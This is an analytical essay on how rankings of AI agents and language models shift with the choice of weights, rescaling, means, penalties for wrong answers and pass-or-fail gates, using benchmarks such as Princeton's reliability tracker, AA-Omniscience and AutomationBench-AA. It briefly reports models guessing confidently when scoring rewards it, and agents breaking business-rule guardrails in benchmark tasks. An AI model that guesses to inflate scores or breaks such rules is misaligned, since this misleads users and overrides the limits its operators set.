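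Conjoint analysis captures the trade-offs better because people choose between whole profiles, and the evaluator infers the weights from their choices. For example, an evaluator could show a buyer the scores of D and F without their names. If the buyer prefers F's scores, consistency should have less than a quarter of the weight. But the method needs many respondents, and the answers depend on who they are and how the evaluator frames the questions.

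### Why equal weights do not give equal influence

A measure on which the systems barely differ has little influence on how their averages differ. If every agent scored .95 on robustness, that measure could not affect the order even with 90% of the weight. Paruolo and colleagues give the example of a dean who averages scores for publications, teaching and administration with equal weights. The three scores are uncorrelated, with a variance of 7 for publications and 1 for each of the others. Publications then account for 78% of the variance in the average, and teaching and administration for 11% each.

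Predictability plays a similar role in the Princeton ranking. Its standard deviation across the 15 agents is about .13, while the other two measures each have one of .04. Its squared correlation with the overall score is about .88, compared with .38 for consistency and .27 for robustness. (These add up to more than 1 because the measures are correlated with each other.) So predictability largely determines whether an agent finishes near the top or the bottom of the full list. It has much less effect among A, B and C, whose predictability scores span only .04, while their consistency scores span .07.

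Evaluators can try to correct for this with a program from *Weights and importance in composite indicators* (Becker, Saisana and colleagues, 2017), which searches for the weights that give each measure its intended influence. But Paruolo and colleagues found that such weights often don't exist, because the measures are correlated.

Giving every measure equal influence on the ranking is probably the wrong aim for someone choosing an agent. Nearly all the agents cope well with simulated faults, so a buyer has little reason to let robustness to faults decide the order. Raising its weight would let tiny differences in robustness offset much larger differences on other measures. A buyer who knows how much a .01 difference in robustness matters relative to the other measures should set the weight accordingly, even if robustness then hardly affects the ranking.

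### Rescaling by the observed range

Rescaling is unavoidable when the measures have different units, such as dollars per attack and calibration error. Princeton's scores already run from 0 to 1, so it is optional there, but many index builders would do it anyway. The most common method, min-max rescaling, gives the worst system on each measure 0 and the best 1:

$$\text{rescaled score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{lowest score}}{\text{highest score} - \text{lowest score}}$$

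*TML-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for data science agents, builds its leaderboard this way, because its competitions use different metrics.

Consistency among the 15 Princeton agents ranges from .69 to .84, so rescaling changes A's .82 to .13/.15, or .87. The table shows the top three agents' equal-weight averages before rescaling and after rescaling with the lowest and highest scores from different sets of agents.

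| Agent | Raw scores | Rescaled over all 15 | Rescaled over A to H | Rescaled over A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | .867 | .844 | .714 | .571 |
| B | .863 | .879 | .707 | .444 |
| C | .850 | .776 | .661 | .417 |

A leads on the raw scores, B leads after rescaling over all 15 agents, and A leads again when the list is shorter. The order changes because dividing by the range changes how much each dimension counts relative to the others. Over the 15 agents, consistency and robustness each have a range of .15, but predictability has a range of .41 because several weak agents score very low on it. After rescaling, .01 of consistency counts as much as .027 of predictability. This gives the same order as weighting the raw scores by about .42 for consistency, .15 for predictability and .42 for robustness. A falls behind B because its whole advantage is in predictability.

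Adding a weak agent to the list can therefore change which of two good agents ranks first. Suppose a sixteenth agent joined with a consistency of .40, a robustness of .60 and middling predictability. The ranges for consistency and robustness would widen, so a given difference in either would count for less in the average, and A would overtake B again, by .942 to .933.

Standardisation, another common method, subtracts the average score on each measure and divides by the standard deviation. It also puts B ahead of A across the 15 agents (1.19 against 1.06). The result again depends on which agents are listed, since every new agent changes the averages and standard deviations. Replacing scores with ranks, a third option, discards the sizes of the gaps and works much like a vote.

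Fixed reference points remove the dependence on the list. The UN's *Technical note 1. Calculating the Human Development Index* sets the minimum for life expectancy at 20 years and the minimum for schooling at zero, because it treats these as subsistence levels or natural zeros. Predictability has a natural reference point too. An agent can score .75 by always stating 50% confidence, which requires no information about its own performance. G and H score less than that. If an evaluator counts .75 as zero and keeps 1 as the maximum, A, B and C score .36, .20 and .24 on predictability. With the other two measures unchanged, A's lead over B grows from .003 to .043.

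Adding another system later cannot change that result, but the choice of reference point still affects how much each dimension counts relative to the others. Starting the scale at .75 makes each point of predictability count four times as much as before. Anyone who fixes reference points should check whether they would also defend the resulting weights.

### Mapping the weights under which each agent leads

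With weights of .4 for consistency, .2 for predictability and .4 for robustness, B has the highest weighted average of the raw scores, at .876, compared with .872 for A and .858 for C. With weights of .15, .20 and .65, in the same order, C leads. An evaluator can work out every set of weights under which each agent comes first, instead of testing sets one at a time.

The method is to subtract one agent's scores from another's. A is .02 behind B on consistency, .04 ahead on predictability and .01 behind on robustness, so A ranks above B when

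$$4w_P > 2w_C + w_R$$

The same subtraction shows that B ranks above C when 7*w_C* > *w_P* + 2*w_R*, and A ranks above C when 5*w_C* + 3*w_P* > 3*w_R*. Since the weights add up to 1, every possible set of weights is a point in a triangle, with all the weight on a single measure at each corner. The boundary of each inequality is a straight line across the triangle, and these lines divide it into regions with different leaders.

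| Leader | Share of the triangle | The agent can lead only if |
|---|---|---|
| A | 47% | predictability has at least 24% of the weight |
| B | 37% | consistency has at least 20% and predictability at most a third |
| C | 11% | robustness has between half and five sixths |
| G | 4% | robustness has at least 78% |

F appears nowhere in this table, although no agent dominates it. F is ahead of C only on predictability, so it can beat C only if predictability has more weight than robustness. It is ahead of A only on robustness, so it can beat A only if robustness has more weight than predictability. Both conditions can't hold at once, so no weighted average of these scores puts F alone in first place. F's best result is a three-way tie at .89, when consistency has no weight and the other two have half each. A buyer who thinks F is the best choice must therefore be using another kind of rule.

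The shares are calculated as if every set of weights were equally plausible, which few buyers would believe. If an evaluator requires each measure to have at least a fifth of the weight, G can no longer lead and C can at best tie for first. A then leads for about two thirds of the remaining sets of weights, and B leads for the rest. With more than three measures the map is hard to draw, but a computer can generate thousands of sets of weights and count how often each system comes first.

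The borders are also inexact, because small errors in the scores can move them. When consistency and robustness have equal weights, A leads B as long as predictability has more than 27% of the total weight. If A's true predictability were .835 instead of .84, the border would move to 30%, close to the 33% that Princeton uses.

The philosophers D'Ambrosio and Hedden argue in *Multidimensional Adjectives* that comparisons like "healthier than" are often vague, because people could reasonably combine the aspects of health in more than one way. On this view, B is clearly more reliable than E, since no set of weights puts E ahead. But whether A is more reliable than B may have no definite answer if both Princeton's weights and weights of .4, .2 and .4 are reasonable.

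Other rankings are less sensitive to the weights. *FinTrace* (2026) ranks 13 language models on financial tasks by the average of nine metrics, some computed by rule and some judged by a language model. When the researchers gave the two groups of metrics equal weight, only one of the 78 pairs of models changed order from the published ranking (Kendall's tau = .974). Ranking the models by the median of the nine metrics gave the same correlation with the published ranking.

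The OECD handbook gives a more mixed example, ranking 23 countries on technological achievement under five weighting methods. Finland comes first or ties for first under all five. South Korea ranges from second to sixth, and the Netherlands from sixth to eleventh. Weights tend to matter most when systems have similar overall scores but different strengths, as A and B do.

### The case for equal weights

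Rabanser and colleagues use equal weights by default, and there are good practical reasons to do so. Anyone can understand and recompute the result, and developers with a stake in the ranking can't tune the weights in their favor. Using equal weights also avoids siding with one group of experts when they disagree about which measure matters most.

The OECD handbook says that most composite indicators use equal weights, but that equal weights are still weights. It describes all weights as value judgements, whatever method produces them, and warns that equal weights can disguise a lack of evidence or agreement. Princeton's equal weights treat .01 of consistency as worth exactly as much as .01 of predictability. An airline that never looks at its agent's confidence figures has no reason to value the two equally.

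Equal weighting also depends on what counts as one measure. Princeton records two metrics for whether an agent follows similar steps in repeated runs. It averages them before combining the result with outcome and resource consistency, because weighting all four metrics equally would make this one aspect half of the consistency score.

This choice matters a good deal for agent C. The three dimensions in the overall score contain ten metrics. A plain average of all ten still puts A first (.863) and B second (.852), but C falls from third to sixth (.806), behind E, F and D. C's order of steps varies between runs, and its confidence barely distinguishes its successes from its failures. The ten-metric average gives both weaknesses more weight.

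Princeton has a reason to prefer its own version, since the Brier score already reflects calibration and discrimination, and averaging all three would partly count the same thing twice. The OECD handbook gives a similar warning about correlated measures, but adds that a high correlation alone doesn't prove double counting. It cites an e-business index in which the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of .88. Someone still has to judge whether the two shares measure different aspects of readiness or the same one.

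### Arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means

Everything so far has used the arithmetic mean, under which the exchange rate stays the same however weak or strong a system is. Two other means make a weakness harder to offset. For *n* scores with equal weights, they are

$$\text{geometric} = (x_1 x_2 \cdots x_n)^{1/n}, \qquad \text{harmonic} = \frac{n}{\frac{1}{x_1} + \frac{1}{x_2} + \cdots + \frac{1}{x_n}}$$

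The OECD handbook compares a country that scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators with one that scores 6 on all of them. Both have an arithmetic mean of 6, but the first has a geometric mean of only 2.14. If each country gains one point on its second indicator, the first country's geometric mean rises by 19% and the other's by 4%. The geometric mean therefore gives countries a stronger incentive than the arithmetic mean to improve where they are weak.

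For agent G, with a consistency of .70 and a robustness of .99, a small gain of .01 in consistency is worth .01 of robustness under the arithmetic mean, about .014 under the geometric mean and .02 under the harmonic mean. This is enough to change its place:

| Agent | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | .867 | .865 | .864 |
| B | .863 | .861 | .859 |
| C | .850 | .846 | .842 |
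| G | .800 | .789 | .780 |
| H | .797 | .792 | .788 |

G's high robustness keeps it just ahead of H under the arithmetic mean, but H's more even scores put it ahead under the other two means. The first six places stay the same. Changing the mean has little effect here because most scores are fairly high and close together, with no severe weaknesses to penalise.

The effect is much larger when a system scores close to zero on something. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, recalculated the average scores from a test of ten cognitive abilities, on which GPT-5 had an arithmetic mean of 58% and GPT-4 had 27%. Under the geometric mean, GPT-5 gets 16% and GPT-4 gets 0%. Under the harmonic mean, both get 0%. Fourati treats the three means as members of one family, which ends with the minimum, where only the weakest score counts. His measure averages over the part of the family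 between the arithmetic and harmonic means, which gives GPT-5 24% and GPT-4 7%.

GPT-5's score of 16% depends heavily on how Fourati handles zeros. The model scored zero on storing long-term memories, and a single zero makes the geometric mean zero. To avoid this, Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth. A replacement ten thousand times larger would still be no more than one point in 100, but it would raise GPT-5's geometric mean to about 40%.

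Min-max rescaling makes zeros a particular problem for the geometric mean because it gives a zero to the worst system on each measure. The ninth agent on Princeton's tracker has the lowest consistency of the 15, so its geometric mean after rescaling would be 0, even though its consistency is only .01 below G's. If only A, B and C were compared, all three would score 0, because each is the worst of the three on one measure.

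The choice of minimum also matters when nobody scores zero. The UN's technical note explains that the maximum doesn't affect relative comparisons under a geometric mean, because dividing a measure by a constant changes every result by the same proportion. But if an evaluator raises the minimum by counting a robustness of .5 as zero, G goes back ahead of H, by .787 to .768. A geometric mean therefore needs a zero that the evaluator can justify, and predictability, as an interval scale, doesn't have one.

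### What happened when the Human Development Index changed its mean

The United Nations switched the Human Development Index (HDI) from an arithmetic to a geometric mean in 2010. Under the old formula, a country could make up for any loss on one dimension with a fixed gain in another dimension's score. According to a defence of the change in *What the new HDI tells us about Africa*, from New York University's DRI, the aim was to make such substitution imperfect. In the technical note, China's uneven scores of .847 for life expectancy, .589 for education and .584 for income have an arithmetic mean of .673 and a geometric mean of .663. The new mean had only a moderate effect on countries' ranks, according to the note.

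The new mean had a much larger effect on the exchange rates. In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, Ravallion (2011) calculated how much extra income per person would keep a country's index constant if life expectancy fell by one year. It was $0.51 a year in Zimbabwe and about $9,000 in the richest countries. A policy that reduced life expectancy in Zimbabwe by a year but raised annual income by 52 cents per person would therefore have raised the country's index. Ravallion found that the new mean had lowered the value of a year of life in all but eight of the 169 countries.

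The reason is that Zimbabwe's income was only just above the index's minimum of $163, the lowest the UN had on record for any country. Its income score was therefore almost zero, so a few extra cents raised the score by a large proportion, and a geometric mean depends on proportional changes. As its designers intended, the formula favoured improvement on the weakest dimension, but in the poorest countries this made life expectancy look almost worthless.

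One defender of the index replied that it was incorrect to calculate such prices at all. His critics answered in NYU DRI's *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010) that he had objected to the old formula because its trade-offs were constant, so he could not consistently call trade-offs irrelevant. The critics' argument is stronger, because any index that lets one dimension offset another must do so at some rate. Ravallion had already argued in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2010) that a different formula could have kept substitution imperfect and largely avoided the strange valuations.

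Anyone ranking AI agents can run the same check before adopting a formula by working out its exchange rates for the weakest and strongest agents. On Princeton's raw scores, the geometric mean gives reasonable rates. A gain of .01 in consistency is worth about .014 of robustness for G and .011 for B. After min-max rescaling over the 15 agents, G's consistency is almost zero, so the same gain is worth .15 of robustness for G, compared with only .007 for B.

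## Setting the price of a wrong answer against an abstention

Whoever designs a test that allows abstention must also decide how many right answers make up for a wrong one. That penalty determines how confident a system must be before a guess improves its expected score. Two leaderboards can rank the same sets of answers in opposite orders because they penalize errors differently.

### The break-even confidence

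Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *L* points. A system with a probability *p* of being right can expect *p* − *L*(1 − *p*) points from answering. That is more than the 0 it would get for abstaining when

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L} = t$$

The threshold *t* is the confidence at which answering and abstaining have the same expected score. An evaluator who wants systems to answer only when they are more than *t* likely to be right should therefore deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer.

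| Cost of a wrong answer | Break-even confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 (plain accuracy) | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1/3 |
| 1 (right minus wrong) | 1/2 |
| 3 | .75 |
| 4 | .80 |
| 9 | .90 |

A buyer can sometimes work out the penalty for a wrong answer from its costs. Suppose a right answer from a support agent saves $5 of staff time, an abstention passes the customer to staff and saves nothing, and a wrong answer costs $20 to fix. A wrong answer then costs four times what a right one saves, so the agent should answer only when it is at least 80% likely to be right.

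Giving partial credit for abstentions has the same effect as penalizing errors. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention 0.75, a system should answer only when its confidence is above 75%. The same threshold applies if a right answer scores 1, a wrong one −3 and an abstention 0. Each score in the second scheme is four times the score in the first, minus 3, so the two schemes rank systems identically.

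### Why accuracy leaderboards reward guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025, OpenAI and Georgia Tech) argues that language models keep guessing partly because the main benchmarks reward it. Plain accuracy scores a wrong answer and an abstention as zero, so a guess with any chance of being right is worthwhile. If one model always admits when it is unsure, and another is identical except that it guesses in those cases, the second will score higher. Developers use such scores to choose between training methods and between models, so a change that makes a model more honest about its ignorance can look like a step backwards. The paper argues that adding a few specialised hallucination tests won't help much while the main benchmarks still reward guessing.

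Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers checked, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and SWE-bench, give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade chats from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, an admission of ignorance could score 3 or 4, as unhelpful, while a fair answer with factual errors could score 5 or 6.

The group's *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026) expanded the argument by comparing two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the rest. o4-mini scored 4.6 points higher on accuracy, although it made 56 more errors per 100 questions.

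Dividing the first gap by the second gives the penalty for a wrong answer at which the two models tie, about .08. GPT-5-mini ranks higher if the penalty is more than a twelfth of the credit for a right answer. Few people would want a smaller penalty for factual questions. When Kalai and colleagues told both models to answer every question, GPT-5-mini was also more accurate, by 21.8% to 20.2%, so o4-mini's original lead came from guessing more readily.

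They also tested a simple way to reduce errors. The model answers a question twice and abstains if its answers disagree. With Google's Gemini 3 Pro, this raised the score for right minus wrong answers from .43 to .52. It also lowered accuracy from .71 to .61, so a developer who watched only accuracy would have rejected the change.

The arithmetic of this argument is sound, but the causal claim that leaderboards have made developers train models to guess has less direct support. These experiments show which model a leaderboard would favour, not how developers respond. It is also sometimes appropriate not to penalise wrong guesses. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests and ranks AI models, accepts that attempts which may fail can be useful when writing new software features, but not when someone asks for a fact.

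### Telling the system the price

Kalai and colleagues propose an "open rubric", which states the penalty for a wrong answer in each question. For example, the instructions might be that errors lose 3 points and that the model should abstain if it is less than 75% likely to be right. This resembles exams such as earlier versions of the American SAT, which deducted marks for wrong answers and told candidates so. If the penalty is hidden, a model tuned for one penalty will do badly at another, and no model can be best at all of them unless it is always right. If the penalty is stated, the model can adjust how readily it guesses.

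Stating the price changes the ranking. The table gives the results of four models on SimpleQA, without the double-checking step.

| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Right minus wrong, no rule stated | Right minus wrong, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | .71 | .43 | .46 |
| GPT-5 | .49 | .05 | .18 |
| Grok 4 | .49 | .02 | .22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | .37 | .07 | .14 |

Claude Opus 4.5 ranks last on accuracy but second when each error subtracts a point. When the prompt states this penalty, Claude ranks last again because GPT-5 and Grok 4 improve more. The gaps among the lower three are small in the middle column, and the researchers did not design the experiment as a controlled comparison between models. Still, the order depends on both the scoring rule and whether the prompt states it.

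The main objection to the proposal is that many models don't follow a stated penalty for wrong answers. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of four small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on short factual questions. Adding one line that told the model to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. Raising the stated threshold from 50% to 90% should also have increased abstentions, but the rate fell by 0.8 points with that line and by 5.5 points without it. Some decisions were inconsistent with any fixed set of beliefs, such as declining a question at a low threshold and answering it at a higher one. In one version, this happened on up to 40% of the questions.

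One possible explanation is that the models couldn't judge their own chances of being right. Moon therefore showed each model its own answer and the probability that it was correct, stated the rule, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On a measure where strictly following the threshold scores 1 and ignoring it scores 0, the 12 versions averaged .037.

Larger models seem to do somewhat better. The four in Kalai and colleagues' experiment abstained more as the stated threshold rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all of them scored below zero without the double-checking step, so they would have done better by never answering. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that, on three benchmarks of varying difficulty, models kept answering almost every question even when the penalties made widespread abstention the best policy.

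These results don't weaken the case against plain accuracy, but they complicate the remedy. When the prompt states the scoring rule, a model's score reflects its knowledge, its judgement of that knowledge and its ability to follow an unusual instruction. Someone who wants to rank products as customers will use them may prefer to leave the penalty out of the prompt. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), an evaluation of systems that look up documents before answering, deducts 4 points for a wrong answer without telling the systems, so it measures how readily each product abstains by default. Kalai and colleagues accept that unstated rules are closer to ordinary use, since people rarely mention a confidence threshold when they ask a question.

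A company that deploys a model can also apply the threshold itself, by collecting a confidence figure for each answer and withholding answers whose figure is below the threshold. Raising the threshold can then never let more answers through. But the method depends on confidence figures that are well calibrated for the questions customers ask. When Moon calibrated them on one set of trivia questions and used them on another, the method did worse at a 75% threshold than simply offering the model the option to abstain.

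### Three rankings from one set of answers

Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience, the factual test whose hallucination rate counts wrong answers as a share of all responses that were not correct. From the same answers it also publishes accuracy and a net score:

$$\text{net score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{right} - \text{wrong}}{\text{all questions}}$$

The net score subtracts 1 point for an error, so its break-even confidence is 50%. The prompt states that admitting ignorance is better than a wrong answer, but it doesn't mention the penalty. A model that is 60% sure gains on average from answering, although a cautious model could reasonably take the prompt as a reason to abstain.

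At the test's launch in November 2025, a model that declined every question would have scored 0 and ranked behind only three of the 36 real models. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation and suggest that a later version could deduct half a point per error. This would also have changed the order of the real models. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a higher net score than GPT-5 (about −6 against −10), but with the half-point penalty, GPT-5 would lead by about 14 to 5. The two would tie at a penalty of 0.83 points per error.

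Another pair of models ties when a wrong answer subtracts exactly as many points as a right answer adds. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 67.2% and a hallucination rate of 72.6%, against 65.4% and 63.6% for Claude Fable 5. Per 100 questions, the newer model gave 1.8 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong ones, so the net scores were equal. The older model is the better choice on this test for anyone who thinks a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good.

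A different model can lead on each of the three measures. In an earlier copy of Artificial Analysis' results, GPT-6 Astra ranked first on net score and Claude Fable 5.1 ranked first on accuracy. MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. A model can reach a rate that low by declining to answer nearly every question.

In the December 2026 results on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page, Claude Fable 5.2 leads on both accuracy (79%) and net score (67). The gap between the two means it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. It failed to answer 21% correctly, so its hallucination rate, the share of those questions that it answered wrongly, was about 57% (51% to 63% allowing for rounding). Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate, 4%, and a model with 1.7 billion parameters has the third lowest, 8%. The current version has 3,000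 questions, down from 6,000 in the original, and leaves out many that had become too easy, so Fable 5.2's scores are not comparable with those of Fable 5.1 from September.

### How the Intelligence Index prices an abstention

Artificial Analysis also combines nine benchmarks into an overall Intelligence Index. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 gives 10% of the total weight to AA-Omniscience accuracy and 5% to the non-hallucination rate, which is 1 minus the hallucination rate. It does not use the net score. Version 4.0, from January 2026, gave accuracy and the non-hallucination rate 6.25% each.

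This way of combining them can reverse the order that the net score gives. In January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro Preview had an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%. Claude Opus 4.5 had 43% and 58%. Gemini led on net score by 13 to 10, as *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reported. (That article describes the hallucination rate as a share of all answers, which can't be right, since 54% and 88% add up to more than 100%.) But the two models' contributions to the index were

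$$6.25 \times (.54 + .12) \approx 4.1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 6.25 \times (.43 + .42) \approx 5.3$$

so Opus gained more than a point on Gemini in the overall index from the test on which Gemini had the better net score. The version 5.0 weights would narrow the gap without closing it, giving Gemini 6.0 points and Opus 6.4. Accuracy would need at least 2.7 times the weight of non-hallucination for Gemini to draw level.

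The index also has an odd property. Take a model with roughly the results of Fable 5.2, which gives 790 right answers and 120 wrong ones in 1,000 questions and abstains on 90. Its hallucination rate is 120/210, or 57.1%, and under the version 5.0 weights the test contributes

$$10 \times .790 + 5 \times (1 - .571) = 10.04$$

points. Now suppose the model learns the answers to ten of the questions on which it had abstained. It has 800 right, 120 wrong and 80 abstentions, which is better by any sensible standard. But its 120 wrong answers are now a larger share of a smaller remainder, so its hallucination rate rises to 60% and its contribution falls to

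$$10 \times .800 + 5 \times (1 - .600) = 10.00$$

To find out when this happens, let *m* be the share of questions the model doesn't get right, *w* the share it gets wrong and *h* = *w*/*m* its hallucination rate. The contribution is 10(1 − *m*) + 5(1 − *w*/*m*). Turning a small share *ε* of the questions from abstentions into right answers lowers *m* and leaves *w* alone, which changes the contribution by about

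$$\varepsilon \left(10 - \frac{5h}{m}\right)$$

This is negative when the hallucination rate *h* is more than twice *m*, the share of questions not answered correctly. In the example, *h* is 57.1% and *m* is 21%. Since *h* can't exceed 100%, only models with an accuracy above 50% can meet the condition. With the equal weights of version 4.0, the condition was *h* > *m*, which Gemini 3 Pro Preview met easily.

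The effect is tiny. Ten more right answers in 1,000 cost the model about .04 points on an index that runs to 100, far too little to matter to a developer or a buyer. The same algebra reveals a larger problem, however, which is that the price of a wrong answer varies from model to model. A model improves its expected contribution by answering one more question only if its chance of being right exceeds

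$$\frac{1}{1 - h + 2m}$$

Under the net score, the corresponding figure is always 50%. The table shows the results of both rules for six models that took the original version of the test. All index contributions are calculated with the version 5.0 weights.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score | Index points | Break-even confidence in the index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.2% | 72.6% | 43 | 8.1 | above 100% |
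| Claude Fable 5 | 65.4% | 63.6% | 43 | 8.4 | 95% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 54% | 88% | 13 | 6.0 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43% | 58% | 10 | 6.4 | 64% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | −10 | 4.9 | 71% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | −6 | 5.3 | 41% |

Under the index, Haiku should answer when it is at least 41% sure, while Fable 5 should answer only when it is at least 95% sure. Fable 5.1 has met the condition above, so even an answer it is certain of would lower its contribution. It is hard to see why a user would want this. A false statement about a drug dose does the same harm whichever model makes it, but the index penalizes an extra error by Fable 5.2 about four times as much as one by Haiku, because Fable 5.2 has so few questions left to get wrong.

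The separate components show a reader whether a model's strength is knowledge or restraint. But Artificial Analysis could publish both and still use the net score in the index, which would apply the same penalty for wrong answers to every model. Gemini 3 Pro Preview would then rank above Claude Opus 4.5 on this component of the index. Opus would still be the better choice for a buyer who loses more than about one and a half times as much from a wrong answer as they gain from a right one.

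## Minimum standards and strict priorities

For some buyers, no amount of strength on one measure can offset weakness on another. A bank may decide, for example, that no gain in accuracy makes up for an agent moving money without permission. Non-compensatory rules build such decisions into a ranking, and the simplest is a pass mark.

### Minimum standards

A minimum standard, or gate, removes every system that scores below a fixed level on some measure. The evaluator then ranks the rest, usually by an average. Suppose a company requires a prompt robustness of at least .85 because its customers phrase requests in their own words. That rules out H, which scores .80, and the leader, A, which scores .84, so B takes first place. D stays because it scores exactly .85.

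A minimum standard doesn't require deciding how much of one measure makes up for a shortfall in another, and it works on an ordinal scale. Whether a system passes doesn't depend on which other systems are on the list. A buyer can explain the standard to a losing bidder in one sentence.

A is excluded over a gap of .01, which is smaller than the effect of a single task. If an agent normally solves 20 airline tasks, failing one of them when it is reworded lowers its average over the two benchmarks by .025. The test therefore can't reliably distinguish A from D. An evaluator could require the lower end of the confidence interval to meet the minimum, but with so few tasks this would exclude many adequate agents.

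Combining several gates can exclude even the top agents. If a buyer requires .75 for consistency, .80 for predictability, .85 for prompt robustness and .98 for safety, only C and D pass, and the top two agents fail. If the consistency requirement rises to .80, no agent passes. Adding gates also raises the chance of wrongly rejecting an adequate agent. If an adequate agent has a 10% chance of wrongly failing each of five independent gates, it has a 41% chance of failing at least one.

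The right minimum standard depends on how an agent is used. Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability requirements should rise with an agent's autonomy. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful coding assistant, because a programmer reviews its work. The same agent would be unacceptable in a customer service role where nobody checks its actions before they take effect.

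### Why safety stays out of the average

Princeton's overall score leaves out safety. If safety were a fourth equal part of the average, an agent that caused severe harm in one task out of 100 would have a safety score of .99, and its overall score would fall by only .0025. A gain of .01 in consistency would offset that. Rabanser and colleagues therefore report safety separately and treat it as a hard constraint.

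Safety scores also vary too little to affect an average much. They range from .95 to 1.00 among the eight agents. Adding safety with equal weight would leave the first six places unchanged and bring H level with G. But small differences in the score can reflect large differences in behaviour. On Princeton's tracker, B breaks a rule in about 6% of its tasks and C in about 1%, yet their safety scores of .97 and 1.00 both look excellent.

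Leaving safety out of the ranking helps only if someone then applies a minimum safety score. The tracker's ranking has no such minimum, so an agent with a very low safety score could still come first. A buyer who required a safety score of at least .98 would rule out B, the runner-up, along with G and H.

Safety-critical industries have long used minimum requirements. Rabanser and colleagues cite mandatory response times for computers in American nuclear reactors and the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. An airliner that misses the target can't make up for it with better fuel economy.

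Tests alone can't establish that an AI agent meets a target like the one in aviation. If a system gets through *n* independent trials without a failure, an evaluator can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Princeton's 191 tasks, run five times each, make 955 runs, so a perfect record would rule out only failure rates above about 0.3%. Even that limit is optimistic, because repeated runs of the same task aren't independent. Nuclear engineers also model thousands of ways a reactor could fail, but this is much harder to do for a language model because nobody fully understands its inner workings.

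### Gates inside a benchmark

Some benchmarks apply a gate to each task instead of to the whole system. AutomationBench-AA has 657 office workflows in simulated versions of apps such as Gmail and Salesforce. The software company Zapier wrote the tasks, and Artificial Analysis runs the test. Each task has objectives, which the agent must achieve, and guardrails, which are business rules that hold at the start and that the agent must not break. Artificial Analysis scores a task zero if the agent breaks any guardrail. Otherwise, the score is the share of objectives the agent completed.

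The gate lowers models' scores substantially. At the July 2026 launch, Claude Fable 5 completed 73% of the objectives but scored only 48.6%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026). Every model broke rules, with averages ranging from 0.46 violations per task for Gemini 3.5 Flash (agent C in the Princeton table) to 1.26 for Qwen3.7 Plus.

The gate can also change the order at the top. On Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA* page of 29 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon is narrowly ahead of Gemini 4 Neon on objectives completed, with both at about 94%. On the gated score, Neon leads 79.3% to 77.8%.

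This gate applies within each task, so the headline figure is still an average and good tasks offset bad ones. An agent that emailed private records to a stranger in five tasks out of 100 would lose at most five points. The penalty also varies with factors unrelated to harm. A violation erases whatever the task would otherwise have earned, so an agent that completed 90% of the objectives loses three times as much as one that completed 30%. Further violations in the same task add no penalty, so an agent that breaks one rule in each of 20 tasks forfeits twice as many tasks as one that breaks ten rules in each of ten tasks.

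Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work, applies two pass-or-fail requirements. The agent reads the documents of a case and drafts a document such as a memo or a disclosure schedule. Three language models judge the draft against 44 to 90 criteria. A judge passes the draft only if it meets every criterion, and the task's score is the share of judges that pass it. The score drops to zero if a separate check finds even one material hallucination, which is a claim that contradicts the case documents or has no basis in them and that would mislead a reader on a point of substance. Artificial Analysis added this check after Harvey, the company behind the tasks, found in studies that hallucinations strongly affect which of two thorough drafts lawyers prefer.

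On Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* page of 3 December 2026, Muse Spark 1.3 meets 96.0% of the criteria, the highest share in the top 15, but ranks tenth with a score of 8.9%. It averages 1.68 material hallucinations per task. Astra for Law 6.2 ranks first with a score of 20.8%, meeting 94.4% of the criteria and averaging 0.03 material hallucinations per task.

The hallucination check only partly explains the low scores. The median task has 55 criteria, and an agent with an independent 96% chance of meeting each one would meet all 55 only about 11% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra at medium effort also averages 0.03 material hallucinations per task, but it meets fewer criteria (90.5%) and ranks twelfth.

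A gate catches only the failures it tests for. The hallucination check, for example, covers the facts of the case but not citations of statutes or earlier rulings, so an invented precedent would not trigger it.

All-or-nothing scoring also discards information. Artificial Analysis (2026) describes a task from another benchmark, EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA, in which an agent must resolve two incidents and give auditors access to a folder of exactly four files. An agent that does everything else correctly but leaves a fifth file in the folder scores zero, the same as one that does nothing. Models pass most of the benchmark's individual checks but complete only about half of its tasks.

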